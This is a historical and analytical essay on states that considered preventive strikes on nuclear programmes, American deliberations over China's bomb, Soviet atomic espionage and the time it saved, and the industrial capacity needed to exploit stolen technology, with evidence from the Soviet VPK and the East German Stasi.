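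States that seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants went beyond angry talk, judging by the cases in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. In the 1980s, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union detected apparent preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help attack one of South Africa's plants. The United States did not take up the proposal.

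Fuhrmann and Kreps found that three conditions made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state seeking the bomb, and sharply different foreign policy interests. According to *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in FORRT's replication register, a later team reran the original code on the original data and got the same estimate for violent conflict, nearly three times its standard error. The rerun confirms the calculation but does not test the result on new cases.

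The pattern fits the commitment problem, since a promise of future restraint is least believable from an old enemy with an unaccountable ruler. Fuhrmann notes that every country attacked before it had the bomb was a non-democracy, although democracies such as Britain, France and India also built nuclear weapons. Israel fought major wars against Iraq and bombed its Osirak reactor, but did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants. With so few attacks, it is hard to separate the effect of autocracy from that of alliances. Britain and France, for example, were democracies but also allies of the United States, the country best able to strike them.

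Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported in an earlier version of the study that fear of retaliation and foreign condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Some individual decisions suggest that it can. India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because officials feared international condemnation, and President George W. Bush declined Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". These findings are compatible, because the likely consequences may do little to stop a badly frightened government from planning an attack but still determine whether it goes ahead. Counting cancelled plans together with executed ones would hide this difference.

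### American deliberations about China's bomb

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. All three conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified were present: American and Chinese soldiers had fought each other in Korea a decade earlier, Mao Zedong's government was highly authoritarian, and the two states opposed each other across most of Asia.

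The first proposals did not involve force. In September 1961 a State Department planner suggested helping India to test a bomb before China did, so that the Chinese test would make less of an impression. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, rejected the idea because he thought encouraging the spread of nuclear weapons would lead "down a jungle path from which I see no exit." In 1962 he approved a propaganda campaign suggesting that the Chinese programme was behind schedule, hoping that Asians would respond to a test by asking why it had taken so long.

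President Kennedy wanted stronger measures. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA director that the president considered a nuclear China intolerable and that the United States should be ready to act. That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, sent the Pentagon a list of ways to coerce Beijing. The list included sabotage, infiltration or invasion by Taiwanese forces, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on nuclear facilities, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The chiefs doubted that open force would work if the United States acted alone, and they warned of retaliation and escalation. They thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union helped the United States.

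Washington therefore tried to win over Moscow, which had fallen out with Beijing. Bundy raised the subject in May 1963 with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who complained instead about a planned NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up that force as part of a wider agreement, but Rusk objected. In July the American envoy Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. He could hardly discuss attacking another communist state while competing with Mao for leadership of the communist movement.

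Taiwan was more willing, and in September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the Taiwanese leader's son, proposed sending commandos to the mainland if the Americans supplied transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a plant as remote as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba, but the two governments agreed to study the idea. Bundy later dismissed the White House discussions as mere talk, but the documents show that the military also drew up a bombing plan that December.

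Robert Johnson, another State Department planner, completed the most detailed analysis of an attack in April 1964. He examined four methods:

| Method of attack | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| American air attack | It would take too many flights to destroy the targets completely |
| Taiwanese air attack | Taiwan lacked the capability, and the United States could not disguise its help |
| Ground attack by agents inside China | No such agents were available |
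| Parachuting in about 100 Taiwanese saboteurs | They could do great damage but not destroy a plant completely |

He expected even a successful attack to gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. Fearon's model assumes that victory is permanent, so a temporary delay changes the calculation. In the illustration above, the declining state's chance of winning falls from 70 to 40 per cent. If its yearly income falls in step, from 0.7 to 0.4 units, each year of delay saves it 0.3 units, and a delay of four or five years is worth about 1 unit today. An attack that costs 2 units, including any retaliation, would therefore lose the state more than it gains.

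Robert Johnson also doubted that a Chinese bomb would shift power much. In a study of October 1963 he argued that China could not reach American territory with its weapons, that the United States could strike China, and that Mao's military policy was fairly cautious. Kennedy was assassinated the next month and probably never saw the study. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that losing even two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. He also thought Johnson had undervalued the effect an attack would have on other countries tempted to build a bomb.

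American intelligence was another reason for caution, although officials did not know how badly wrong it was. China's first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, but officials assumed it would use plutonium and believed that Baotou had a reactor to produce it. Baotou had no such reactor. Robert Johnson thought the Lanzhou plant might never be finished, but it had produced its first usable material by mid-January 1964. Commandos sent to Baotou would have been looking for plutonium production, though a raid might still have caused some disruption because the site made a uranium compound used in enrichment.

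On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China's nuclear test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson agreed that day. They left open the options of attacking if war broke out with China and of approaching Moscow once more. Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. China tested its bomb on 16 October. The Soviet refusal mattered, as did Johnson's wish to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. He was also campaigning for election as the candidate of peace. Afterwards the United States used trade controls to slow the Chinese programme, which was cheaper than force and much less likely to start a war.

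The decision fits the theory because officials who expected a small shift in power saw less reason to fight than Kennedy, who expected a large one. But the theory would have explained an attack ordered by Kennedy just as well, so analysts can predict little from it unless they know what the leaders believed. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. As American analysts had forecast, China did not become markedly more aggressive after its test, although nobody could have been sure of that in 1964.

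### Why theft often comes first

None of the American options involved stealing China's designs, because the United States already had the bomb. Theft is most attractive to a state that is behind and wants the same technology, and such a state has several reasons to try theft before force.

Theft is cheap compared with an air campaign or a commando raid. A few well-placed sources may supply results that took the victim years to produce. A government can start recruiting sources long before it knows whether the programme will succeed, and it loses little if the technology proves disappointing.

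The victim of a theft may never notice it, and a government accused of spying can dispute the evidence. Exposure usually leads to arrests, expulsions and a diplomatic quarrel, while a bombed plant puts the victim's leaders under much stronger pressure to retaliate.

Most importantly, theft can help the thief even if the victim's programme continues undamaged. In Fearon's terms, a rival that keeps pace limits the rise in the other state's chance of winning from p₁ to p₂. In the earlier example, a declining state that could keep this chance to 35 per cent instead of 60 would no longer need to attack. Spies also learn which machines and people a programme depends on, which a government would need to know before trying sabotage.

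These advantages are smaller when time is short, because the victim's programme keeps advancing while the thief learns to use what it has taken. If the first state to finish could quickly disarm or dominate the others, a rival that expected to finish second even with what it had stolen would have to consider sabotage, attack or a negotiated limit.

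## Soviet theft from the Manhattan Project and the time it saved

The Soviet Union stole atomic secrets from Britain and the United States for almost four years before it made building its own bomb an urgent priority. The first important report reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, and Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, after the Americans had destroyed Hiroshima. Four years later Soviet physicists exploded a copy of an American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, publicly confirmed the copying in 1992. Historians still disagree about how much time the spying saved.

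### The sources and what they could know

The first serious leak came from London. In July 1941 a committee of six physicists told the British government, in the MAUD report, that a bomb could be built in two or three years with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium, which contains far more of the rare form uranium-235 than natural uranium does. David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* that John Cairncross passed the report to Soviet intelligence and that it reached Moscow in October.

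Cairncross was private secretary to Lord Hankey, who chaired the committee supervising the British work. He could read everything that came to Hankey's office, according to the espionage historian John Earl Haynes (*John Earl Haynes's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, identifies the source as the diplomat Donald Maclean. Cairncross is likelier because of his access, and Holloway's book, quoted in The New York Review of Books, identifies him as "almost certainly" the source.

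For the next two years Moscow learned about the American project mainly through Britain, because Britain and the United States exchanged results. The Soviet security service, later called the KGB, approached many scientists in the United States with almost no success. Its rival, the military intelligence service GRU, did slightly better. In 1944 the KGB acquired several good sources within months.

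Klaus Fuchs was the most valuable Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. He was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. In 1941 he joined British weapons research and volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union. Britain sent him to America in late 1943 with a delegation of its scientists. He worked first in New York on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through very fine filters. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, and joined the theoretical division. He helped develop the plutonium bomb, so he understood the design as a whole.

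The implosion design was worth stealing because plutonium will not work in the simplest kind of bomb. The Hiroshima bomb was of that simple kind and fired one piece of uranium-235 into another. Neither piece could sustain an explosive chain reaction alone, but together they made a critical mass, the smallest amount that can. A plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which conventional explosives surround a core and crush it. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so a core squeezed to twice its normal density needs only a quarter as much plutonium. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Fuchs gave the Soviets the key information on implosion, with a sketch of the bomb, its components and its important dimensions.

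Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, had graduated from Harvard at 18. While on leave in New York in autumn 1944, he went to considerable trouble to find a Soviet intelligence officer and offer his services. He supplied information on separating uranium, among other things. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, knew much less physics but could handle the hardware, and gave the Soviets part of a plutonium bomb's triggering mechanism.

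Historians identified Oscar Seborer only in 2019. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Haynes and his colleague Harvey Klehr found an informant's account in which a member of Seborer's circle said Seborer had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb". This account is second-hand, and the historians were still waiting for files that might show what his work involved, so it is unclear how much his spying mattered.

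Other spies worked on the factories. Russell McNutt, an engineer in New York, helped to design the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The KGB wanted him to move there, but he refused because he had invested in a holiday resort in upstate New York. George Koval, an American with a Moscow engineering degree and GRU training, worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later in Ohio. Alan Nunn May supplied 162 micrograms of uranium-235 and data on a Canadian reactor. In all, Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*.

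Most of these people spied out of conviction. Hall told the KGB that the Soviet Union should keep up with the work so that it would not become "a power subjected to blackmail" at a peace conference. Fuchs thought it intolerable that Britain and America were hiding the research from an ally. Shamberg writes that Fuchs always refused payment. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, drawing on research in KGB records, reports that he later accepted some and told his courier he was doing so to prove his loyalty. In both accounts he began spying without pay, so a security officer looking for debts or sudden wealth would have had little reason to suspect him.

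### Why the project leaked

The Manhattan Project had guards, censorship, informers and strict compartmentation, but it also needed thousands of scientists and engineers quickly, and few people had the right training. The project hired Hall on his professors' recommendation. The army drafted Koval, noticed his high scores on its technical tests, gave him more engineering training and assigned him to atomic work. He had left his Moscow degree off the forms. Haynes calls the posting "sheer luck" for the GRU.

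The alliance with Britain gave Soviet intelligence another way into the project. Fuchs had already been spying for about two years when he arrived with an official British delegation. The Americans relied on Britain to vet its delegates, and Britain needed physicists as badly as they did.

American counterintelligence was also divided between the FBI and army security, which did not always tell each other what they were doing. Both were following Martin Kamen, a chemist at Berkeley, when he met a Soviet intelligence officer for lunch. Their surveillance teams tried to enter the restaurant at the same moment, recognised each other and took opposite sides of the room. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the project's leaders also cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies.

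Still, the security system had successes. When the FBI saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the project's Chicago laboratory, meeting a known GRU officer, the army called him up as a reserve officer and sent him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. The project dismissed Kamen, who said he had discussed only nuclear medicine, and removed Joseph Weinberg, a Berkeley physicist whom an FBI microphone had caught offering help to a Communist Party organiser. These methods worked best against people who met known communists or Soviet officials. Fuchs met Harry Gold, an American chemist who worked as a courier, and attracted much less attention. The British and Americans identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet cables.

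### What compartmentation cost in speed

Groves, the project's director, called compartmentation "the very heart of security" in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). He also believed it kept scientists busy with their own tasks. Many scientists thought it slowed them down. Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, complained about it throughout the war, and Edward Condon resigned as associate director of Los Alamos within weeks of taking the job, partly because of the security rules. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, obtained an exception that let his scientists discuss the whole problem among themselves, including at a regular colloquium, while the project kept the sites separate from one another.

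The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in *"Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!"* (1985) that the young soldiers who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After he obtained permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Their rate rose ninefold, but Feynman had also taken charge of the group, and the soldiers had found better ways to organise the calculations. Keeping this group ignorant was plainly wasteful, but nobody can say how many months compartmentation added to the project as a whole, or whether it added any to the production of uranium and plutonium, which took most of the effort.

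Oppenheimer's exception helped Fuchs and Hall, who worked among people discussing the whole bomb, but open discussion only partly explains the leak. Fuchs would have learned most of the design under almost any workable rule, because a theorist has to know what is imploding to calculate how the implosion behaves. Compartmentation at the other sites also restricted each spy more than it restricted Moscow, which could combine McNutt's plant designs with Fuchs's physics.

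### How the material reached Kurchatov

The reports went first to Lavrenti Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police. He thought the information from Cambridge-educated spies such as Cairncross was suspiciously good and might be a trick to make the Soviet Union waste scarce resources. "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar," he told an intelligence adviser, according to The Independent. The German army was also approaching Moscow in October 1941, so a weapon that might be ready in three years was not an obvious priority, and the MAUD report went unused for about a year.

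In late 1942 officials showed it to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist whom the government was about to put in charge of a small atomic project. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. By July 1943 he had analysed 237 reports on American work. Shamberg gives the subjects of most of them:

| Subject | Reports |
|---|---|
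| Chemistry of uranium, including how to make pure metal | 55 |
| Reactors using heavy water | 32 |
| Reactors using graphite | 29 |
| Gaseous diffusion | 29 |
| Separation by centrifuge | 18 |
| Plutonium and neptunium | 14 |
| Design of a uranium-235 bomb | 10 |

Only ten of these reports dealt directly with bomb design, while at least 163 concerned the production of bomb materials. Stolen designs were therefore only part of the help the Soviets received. Kurchatov wrote that espionage had let them "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the spies' contribution.

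Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where the ideas came from. Carnegie Quarterly, drawing on Holloway's research, reports that he instead suggested promising lines of research in seminars and let them do the work. He later had permission to share some documents with Khariton and a few others. Khariton first heard of Fuchs when the British arrested him in 1950.

Because of this secrecy, most Soviet designers did not know they were following a tested American bomb, so they had to justify each choice from first principles. Shamberg repeats a story about a design manager who was leaning on the first Soviet hydrogen bomb shortly before its test in 1953. He had just heard the prime minister announce that the country had such a weapon, and he marvelled that some other secret laboratory must have built one.

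The stolen reports produced rather little until Hiroshima. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory employed 74 people, including 25 scientists. In May 1945, two months before the first American test, Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for about 400 more people. Fuchs had by then reported that a test was coming. The atomic bombing of Japan, which everyone could read about in the newspapers, finally persuaded Stalin, and in August he gave Beria control of the project and almost unlimited resources. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved in some way, about half of them in mining and prospecting.

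### Copying the American bomb

In October 1945 Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Soviet physicists argued about whether to use their own ideas. Peter Kapitsa, the most eminent of them, told Stalin that November that the American way was long and expensive and that Soviet scientists should find a better one. He also compared Beria to a conductor who could not read the score. Kapitsa left the project within weeks and later lost his institute.

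Khariton told Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, that he supported copying the American design because relations with the United States were getting worse and the design had already worked. His team still had to check it. "We had to repeat all the work done by the Americans," he said, because they had sketches but not all the calculations, and the sketches might be false. Moscow had received the implosion design from two separate spies, which made deception less likely, but Soviet engineers could not learn how to make the parts from the agreement between two documents. Shamberg adds that they had no information on how to detonate the charge. That is hard to reconcile with Greenglass's sample, though a sample of one component would not have explained the whole system.

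The scientists had personal reasons for caution. Veterans of the project recalled that Beria kept a list of who would receive which medal if the test succeeded, and that those in line for the highest honour would be shot if it failed, with lesser punishments for the others. The story may have been exaggerated, but Beria did fear deception. Minutes after the 1949 test, he telephoned a Soviet physicist who had watched an American test at Bikini Atoll in 1946 to ask whether this one looked the same.

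Copying the American bomb delayed a better Soviet one. Khariton's group slowed work on its own design to finish the copy. It began experiments on its own design in the spring of 1948 and tested it in 1951. The new bomb weighed a little over half as much as the copy and was about twice as powerful. Stalin had chosen an earlier and more certain test over a more useful weapon. Khariton suggested that the Soviet Union had too little plutonium to keep any bombs in stock between the tests of the two designs, so the delay may have mattered less than it seems.

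### Whether uranium set the date

The uranium shortage is the main reason to doubt that the stolen design saved much time. When Stalin put Colonel Chirkov in charge of uranium mining in Central Asia, he told him that the country should have a bomb in about five years. Stalin said Kurchatov had assured the leadership that this was realistic if he could get uranium, without making a design a condition.

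In August 1945 nobody in Moscow knew where the uranium for the Soviet bomb programme would come from. Kurchatov's first experimental reactor alone would need about 50 tons of pure uranium metal. Soviet miners in the Pamir mountains were carrying ore down on donkeys and sometimes camels. In April that year the mines had only 565 workers, including builders.

The Soviet Union found uranium for its experimental reactor in Germany. In May 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton searched the occupied east of the country for the remains of the German atomic project. He and the physicist Isaak Kikoin found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town called Neustadt. American troops had already removed about 1,000 tons from territory due to pass to Soviet control, but the 100 tons were enough for the reactor, which started up on 25 December 1946. Holloway reports that Kurchatov told Khariton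 the find had saved them a year. If he was right, the captured uranium saved as much time on that reactor as some writers say the stolen bomb design did. Nikolaus Riehl, a German scientist working at Elektrostal, helped to turn uranium into pure metal.

Mines in Eastern Europe, above all in East Germany, then supplied most of the uranium, as Shamberg's figures show:

| Year | Tons from Soviet Central Asia | Tons from Eastern Europe |
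|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 |

The first Soviet bomb contained 6.5 kilograms of plutonium, by Khariton's account. Shamberg writes that the Soviets extracted plutonium equal to only 0.01 per cent of the uranium they removed from the reactor. At that rate, the bomb required about 65 tons of uranium, almost exactly what the Central Asian mines produced in 1947. The uranium then had to spend months in a production reactor before chemists could separate the plutonium.

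The two halves of the project advanced side by side, and Shamberg's dates show which finished later:

| Date | Bomb design | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Government founds the design laboratory | Experimental reactor starts |
| Mid-1948 | Physicists settle the mass of the charge | First production reactor reaches full power |
| January 1949 | Designers solve the last design problems | Breakdowns force a shutdown until late March |
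| April 1949 | Tests of the bomb continue | Plant produces its first 8.7 grams of metal |
| August 1949 | Test on the 29th | Plant completes the two halves of the core |

The designers had therefore solved their problems about seven months before the plutonium core existed. On the simplest reading, a slightly slower design effort would not have delayed the test. This agrees with Gordin's view of what held the project back.

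But the design ran late. The government originally ordered experimental bombs by September 1947 and had to extend the deadline to March 1949, even though the team was working from a stolen plan. The tests between January and August 1949 were also necessary. Suppose copying saved a year of design work and did not affect plutonium production. Without copying, the designers would have finished in January 1950. If the later tests still took seven months, the explosion would have come a year late. If the designers could have done most of those tests earlier, it would have come about five months late. If copying saved two years, the delay would have been between 17 months and two years.

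*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives another reason not to treat uranium and design as separate, arguing that the stolen design eased the Soviet uranium shortage. With such poor ore, extracting enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive than making plutonium, but plutonium was useful only to someone who could build an implosion bomb. By helping the Soviets build one, the theft weakened Groves's attempt to corner the world's uranium.

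This argument is valid but incomplete, because Kurchatov had settled on plutonium in 1943, before Fuchs reached Los Alamos. The Americans had discovered that plutonium required implosion, and Soviet physicists would probably have done the same once they had enough plutonium to study. But their first production reactor did not run until June 1948, so they would have learned it late. Starting on implosion then, with no plan to follow, could easily have delayed them by more than a year.

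The spies' help with uranium enrichment, however, can hardly have changed the date of the first Soviet test, because that bomb used plutonium. The Soviet diffusion plant also ran into serious trouble in 1948 and enriched uranium to only 75 per cent, too little for a bomb. McNutt's drawings may have helped with later weapons. The Smyth Report, an official history that the American government published in August 1945, also helped. Shamberg credits it with leading Soviet scientists to choose gaseous diffusion as their main enrichment method. Estimates of what the spies contributed should therefore exclude what Soviet scientists could learn from the report.

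### Estimates of the time saved

Holloway gives the most widely used estimate. Carnegie Quarterly reports his view that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which means that espionage saved between about a year and a half and a little over three years. He bases this mainly on the quality of Soviet physics. In 1941, before seeing any secret documents, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the British figure, starting from a method that the physicist Rudolf Peierls had published. Physicists this capable could make good use of stolen reports, but they could also have built a bomb without them, more slowly.

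Khariton told Higgins that the stolen plans had brought the explosion forward "by two or three years". He knew the work better than anyone, and as a scientist defending his profession he might have preferred a smaller number, but he was 89 and describing decisions almost half a century old. Shamberg, citing several Russian publications, estimates that the American design saved one year. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Khariton was speaking of the whole programme and Shamberg of the design alone.

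Much of the argument in Russia has been about who deserves credit for the bomb. In the 1990s former intelligence officers such as Pavel Sudoplatov claimed that it was chiefly their achievement. Khariton and his colleague Yuri Smirnov answered in *The Khariton version* (1993) that physicists had built it, and *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993) presents their evidence from Soviet research before 1941. Even the Russian foreign intelligence service sided with the scientists. According to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, one of its senior officials said a bomb was "not such a simple device that someone could look at and copy". In 1994 Khariton and Smirnov called the spies' role "outstanding" and, in the same article, endorsed an official statement that it was "subsidiary". Both descriptions can be true, since the scientists did most of the work but finished it sooner because of the spies.

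The Soviet design tested in 1951 offers a rough check on these estimates. Khariton's group had it ready two years after its copy of the American bomb, even though it spent much of that time on the copy. Without the American plan, the group could have put everyone on its own design from 1946, so design work alone probably would not have delayed the first Soviet bomb much beyond 1951. But the designers had also learned from building the copy, and Beria might have taken longer to accept an untested design.

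The evidence best fits a saving of one to two years. The saving could have been as little as five or six months if the designers would have worked faster under pressure without the intelligence, and had to wait for plutonium anyway. Three years is also possible, if the early reports on reactors and uranium chemistry kept the plutonium programme from making mistakes that would have delayed it. Nobody has worked out how many months those reports saved, and they may have mattered more than the famous sketch of the bomb.

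All of Holloway's dates fall before mid-1953, so the Americans' "most probable" date would have been too late even without Soviet spies at Los Alamos.

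## What it takes to turn stolen designs into working technology

Soviet designers had a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb by October 1945 but still needed almost four years and a new mining industry to build one. Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. It depends on having scientists, suppliers and factories that are already fairly close to doing the work without help.

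### From a stolen file to a production line

Engineers have to understand a stolen design before they can build from it. Drawings give dimensions and materials but often leave out the reasons, so engineers cannot tell which measurements matter and which the designer chose for convenience. Complicated objects take longer to understand. To copy the more advanced microchips of the 1980s from a sample, engineers would have had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and work out how they fitted together, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). Stolen AI model weights largely avoid this problem, because a computer can run them even if nobody understands them.

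The copier also needs materials, parts and machine tools, which the victim may have bought from specialist suppliers and never learned to make. Even with a full set of drawings for a jet engine, a copier still needs a furnace to cast the blades. A copier who cannot buy the right alloy has to use another, which may be heavier or weaken at a lower temperature, and redesign the parts around it.

Much of what a workforce knows is tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill people gain by doing the work, such as recognising by its sound that a bearing is about to fail. An article in War on the Rocks quotes Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Anyone copying a stolen design has to rediscover these skills through failed attempts or hire somebody who has them.

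Testing takes time even when the design is right, because the copier's factory may introduce faults the original never had. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. Engineers would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that their copy fails less often than that, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Stolen test results for the original engine can show them what to look for, but cannot replace these trials.

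A working sample may still be far from mass production. If a product goes through 500 manufacturing steps, any of which can ruin it, and each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, fewer than one item in 100 survives. At 99.9 per cent, about 61 in 100 survive. A laboratory can accept the lower yield because it needs only one good item to show that the design works, but a factory with that yield would go bankrupt.

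### The Soviet collection system

The Soviet Union tried to make theft more useful by letting its weapons designers order what they needed. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) brought together the heads of the main defence ministries and oversaw all Soviet weapons from research to production. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* dates the commission's growing effort to obtain Western defence technology from the late 1960s. Most of the public detail comes from a 1985 study released by the Pentagon. The CIA directed the study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985).

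The process began when a design bureau in one of 12 industries asked for a particular document or machine. The VPK turned approved requests into collection orders, which could include a priority code, a spending limit and the agency responsible. Some also named the foreign company or the person that had the item. The VPK divided the orders among the KGB, the GRU and at least four other Soviet organisations, and East European intelligence services took on some of the work. The State Committee for Science and Technology processed what came back and monitored how the industries used it. Each year the ministries evaluated their acquisitions and the VPK reported the results to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

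In the early 1980s, the Soviet electronics ministry asked for an American machine that tested memory chips. The VPK budgeted up to 4.5 million roubles, about $12.6 million at the study's conversion rate, and assigned the order to the KGB and the Ministry of Foreign Trade. They obtained the machine, and Soviet engineers copied its design, which saved several hundred person-years of work. The original could also help them copy Western chips.

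The VPK shows how central direction can help a state to steal as well as make it a target, although it covered every kind of weapon rather than a single technology. Intelligence officers knew what the designers wanted, and the designers received material for projects already under way. Competing companies would find this harder, since each would have to reveal its technical weaknesses to the others.

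The study gives these figures for the system:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Orders issued each year, early 1980s | More than 3,500 |
| Orders fully or partly met each year | About a third |
| Money set aside each year | About 500 million roubles |
| Items of hardware obtained, 1976–80 | More than 30,000, of which engineers used about half |
| Documents obtained, 1976–80 | More than 400,000, of which engineers used about a fifth |
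| Research costs saved, 1976–80 | 1.4 billion roubles |

Engineers used more of the hardware than of the documents, perhaps because they could take a machine apart, measure it and run it. Most orders for "technology" were for hardware alone. The documents also varied greatly in value. Soviet officials judged only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders fully met in 1976–80 to be among the most significant for military research, and the intelligence services and their East European partners had supplied about 90 per cent of those.

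The VPK set aside 500 million roubles a year, or 2.5 billion over five years, and counted 1.4 billion in savings. These figures don't establish that the system lost money, because the VPK may not have spent the whole fund, and it calculated savings for only some of the acquisitions. The savings figure probably excluded capital costs and the value of having a better weapon. But Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to make themselves look more important.

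Soviet officials estimated that stolen documents on the American F-18 fighter saved five years and 35 million roubles in developing a new radar for their own fighters. More generally, according to the study, Western technology cut up to two years from research projects at an advanced stage and up to five from those at an earlier one. But the study also found that the basic time needed to field an advanced Soviet weapon remained about the same. The Soviet Union appears to have used the help mainly to build more sophisticated weapons, and the remaining work took as long as before. According to the study, the main Soviet weaknesses were in designing, testing and integrating advanced systems and in mass-producing them, all of which come after the theft.

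The US government had an interest in stressing Soviet success because it wanted defence contractors, foreign governments and others to guard their technology better. Gates (1985), the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told outside commentators in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that thousands of copies of the study were going to these groups. The admission that fielding times had hardly changed is more believable because it did not help the government's case.

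The study also questioned whether copying would keep working for microchips. The Soviet version of Intel's 8080A processor was so close to the original that its makers included the American part number in their own. Newer chips had far more connections and needed more difficult manufacturing processes, so the study predicted that each copy would take longer and the Soviet Union would fall further behind.

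### What industrial espionage did for East Germany

The best statistical evidence on how much stolen technology helps an economy comes from East Germany. The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, the country's security service, used a database called SIRA to log the scientific and technical information that its sources in the West supplied. The database survived the collapse of the East German state by luck, and Glitz and Meyersson used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) to estimate the economic effect of the spying.

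The database lists 189,725 pieces of information from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Stasi evaluators had labelled each piece with keywords such as "optics" or "IBM". The economists matched as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 branches of industry, which let them assign 151,627 of the items to a branch. About 100,000 of these concerned computers, electronics and office equipment. The typical informant delivered four items, while the most productive, at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344.

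For each industry, the economists then compared total factor productivity in the two Germanys. This measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital, so it rises when technology improves. As the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, sets out, they estimated a relationship of roughly this form:

change in the gap over the next three years = β × (information received in the past three years ÷ East German output) + other factors

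One study found that East German industries which received more stolen information caught up with West German productivity faster, or fell behind more slowly, after accounting for differences in patenting, the size of the gap at the start, and anything specific to the industry or the year. The gap was measured as the logarithm of West German productivity relative to East German productivity.

The Stasi might have spied most where it expected East Germany to catch up anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit. To check this, the economists used only differences in spying that the Stasi was unlikely to have planned. One test relied on informants already in place in 1970, and another on productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or changed jobs. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the main method. The economists also found no sign that 18 other countries,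 which had not received the Stasi's information, gained on West Germany when that information reached East Germany.

The published study concludes that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower in 1989 without the espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) presents the same result as a gain, with the spying keeping East German productivity about 15 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, which was worth roughly €10 billion a year.

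The evidence that espionage helped East Germany is fairly strong, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the economists calculate it. The 2017 version of the paper put West German productivity 189 per cent above East German in 1989 and estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. That implies East Germany's relative productivity would have been only about 2 per cent lower, a sixth of the published figure.

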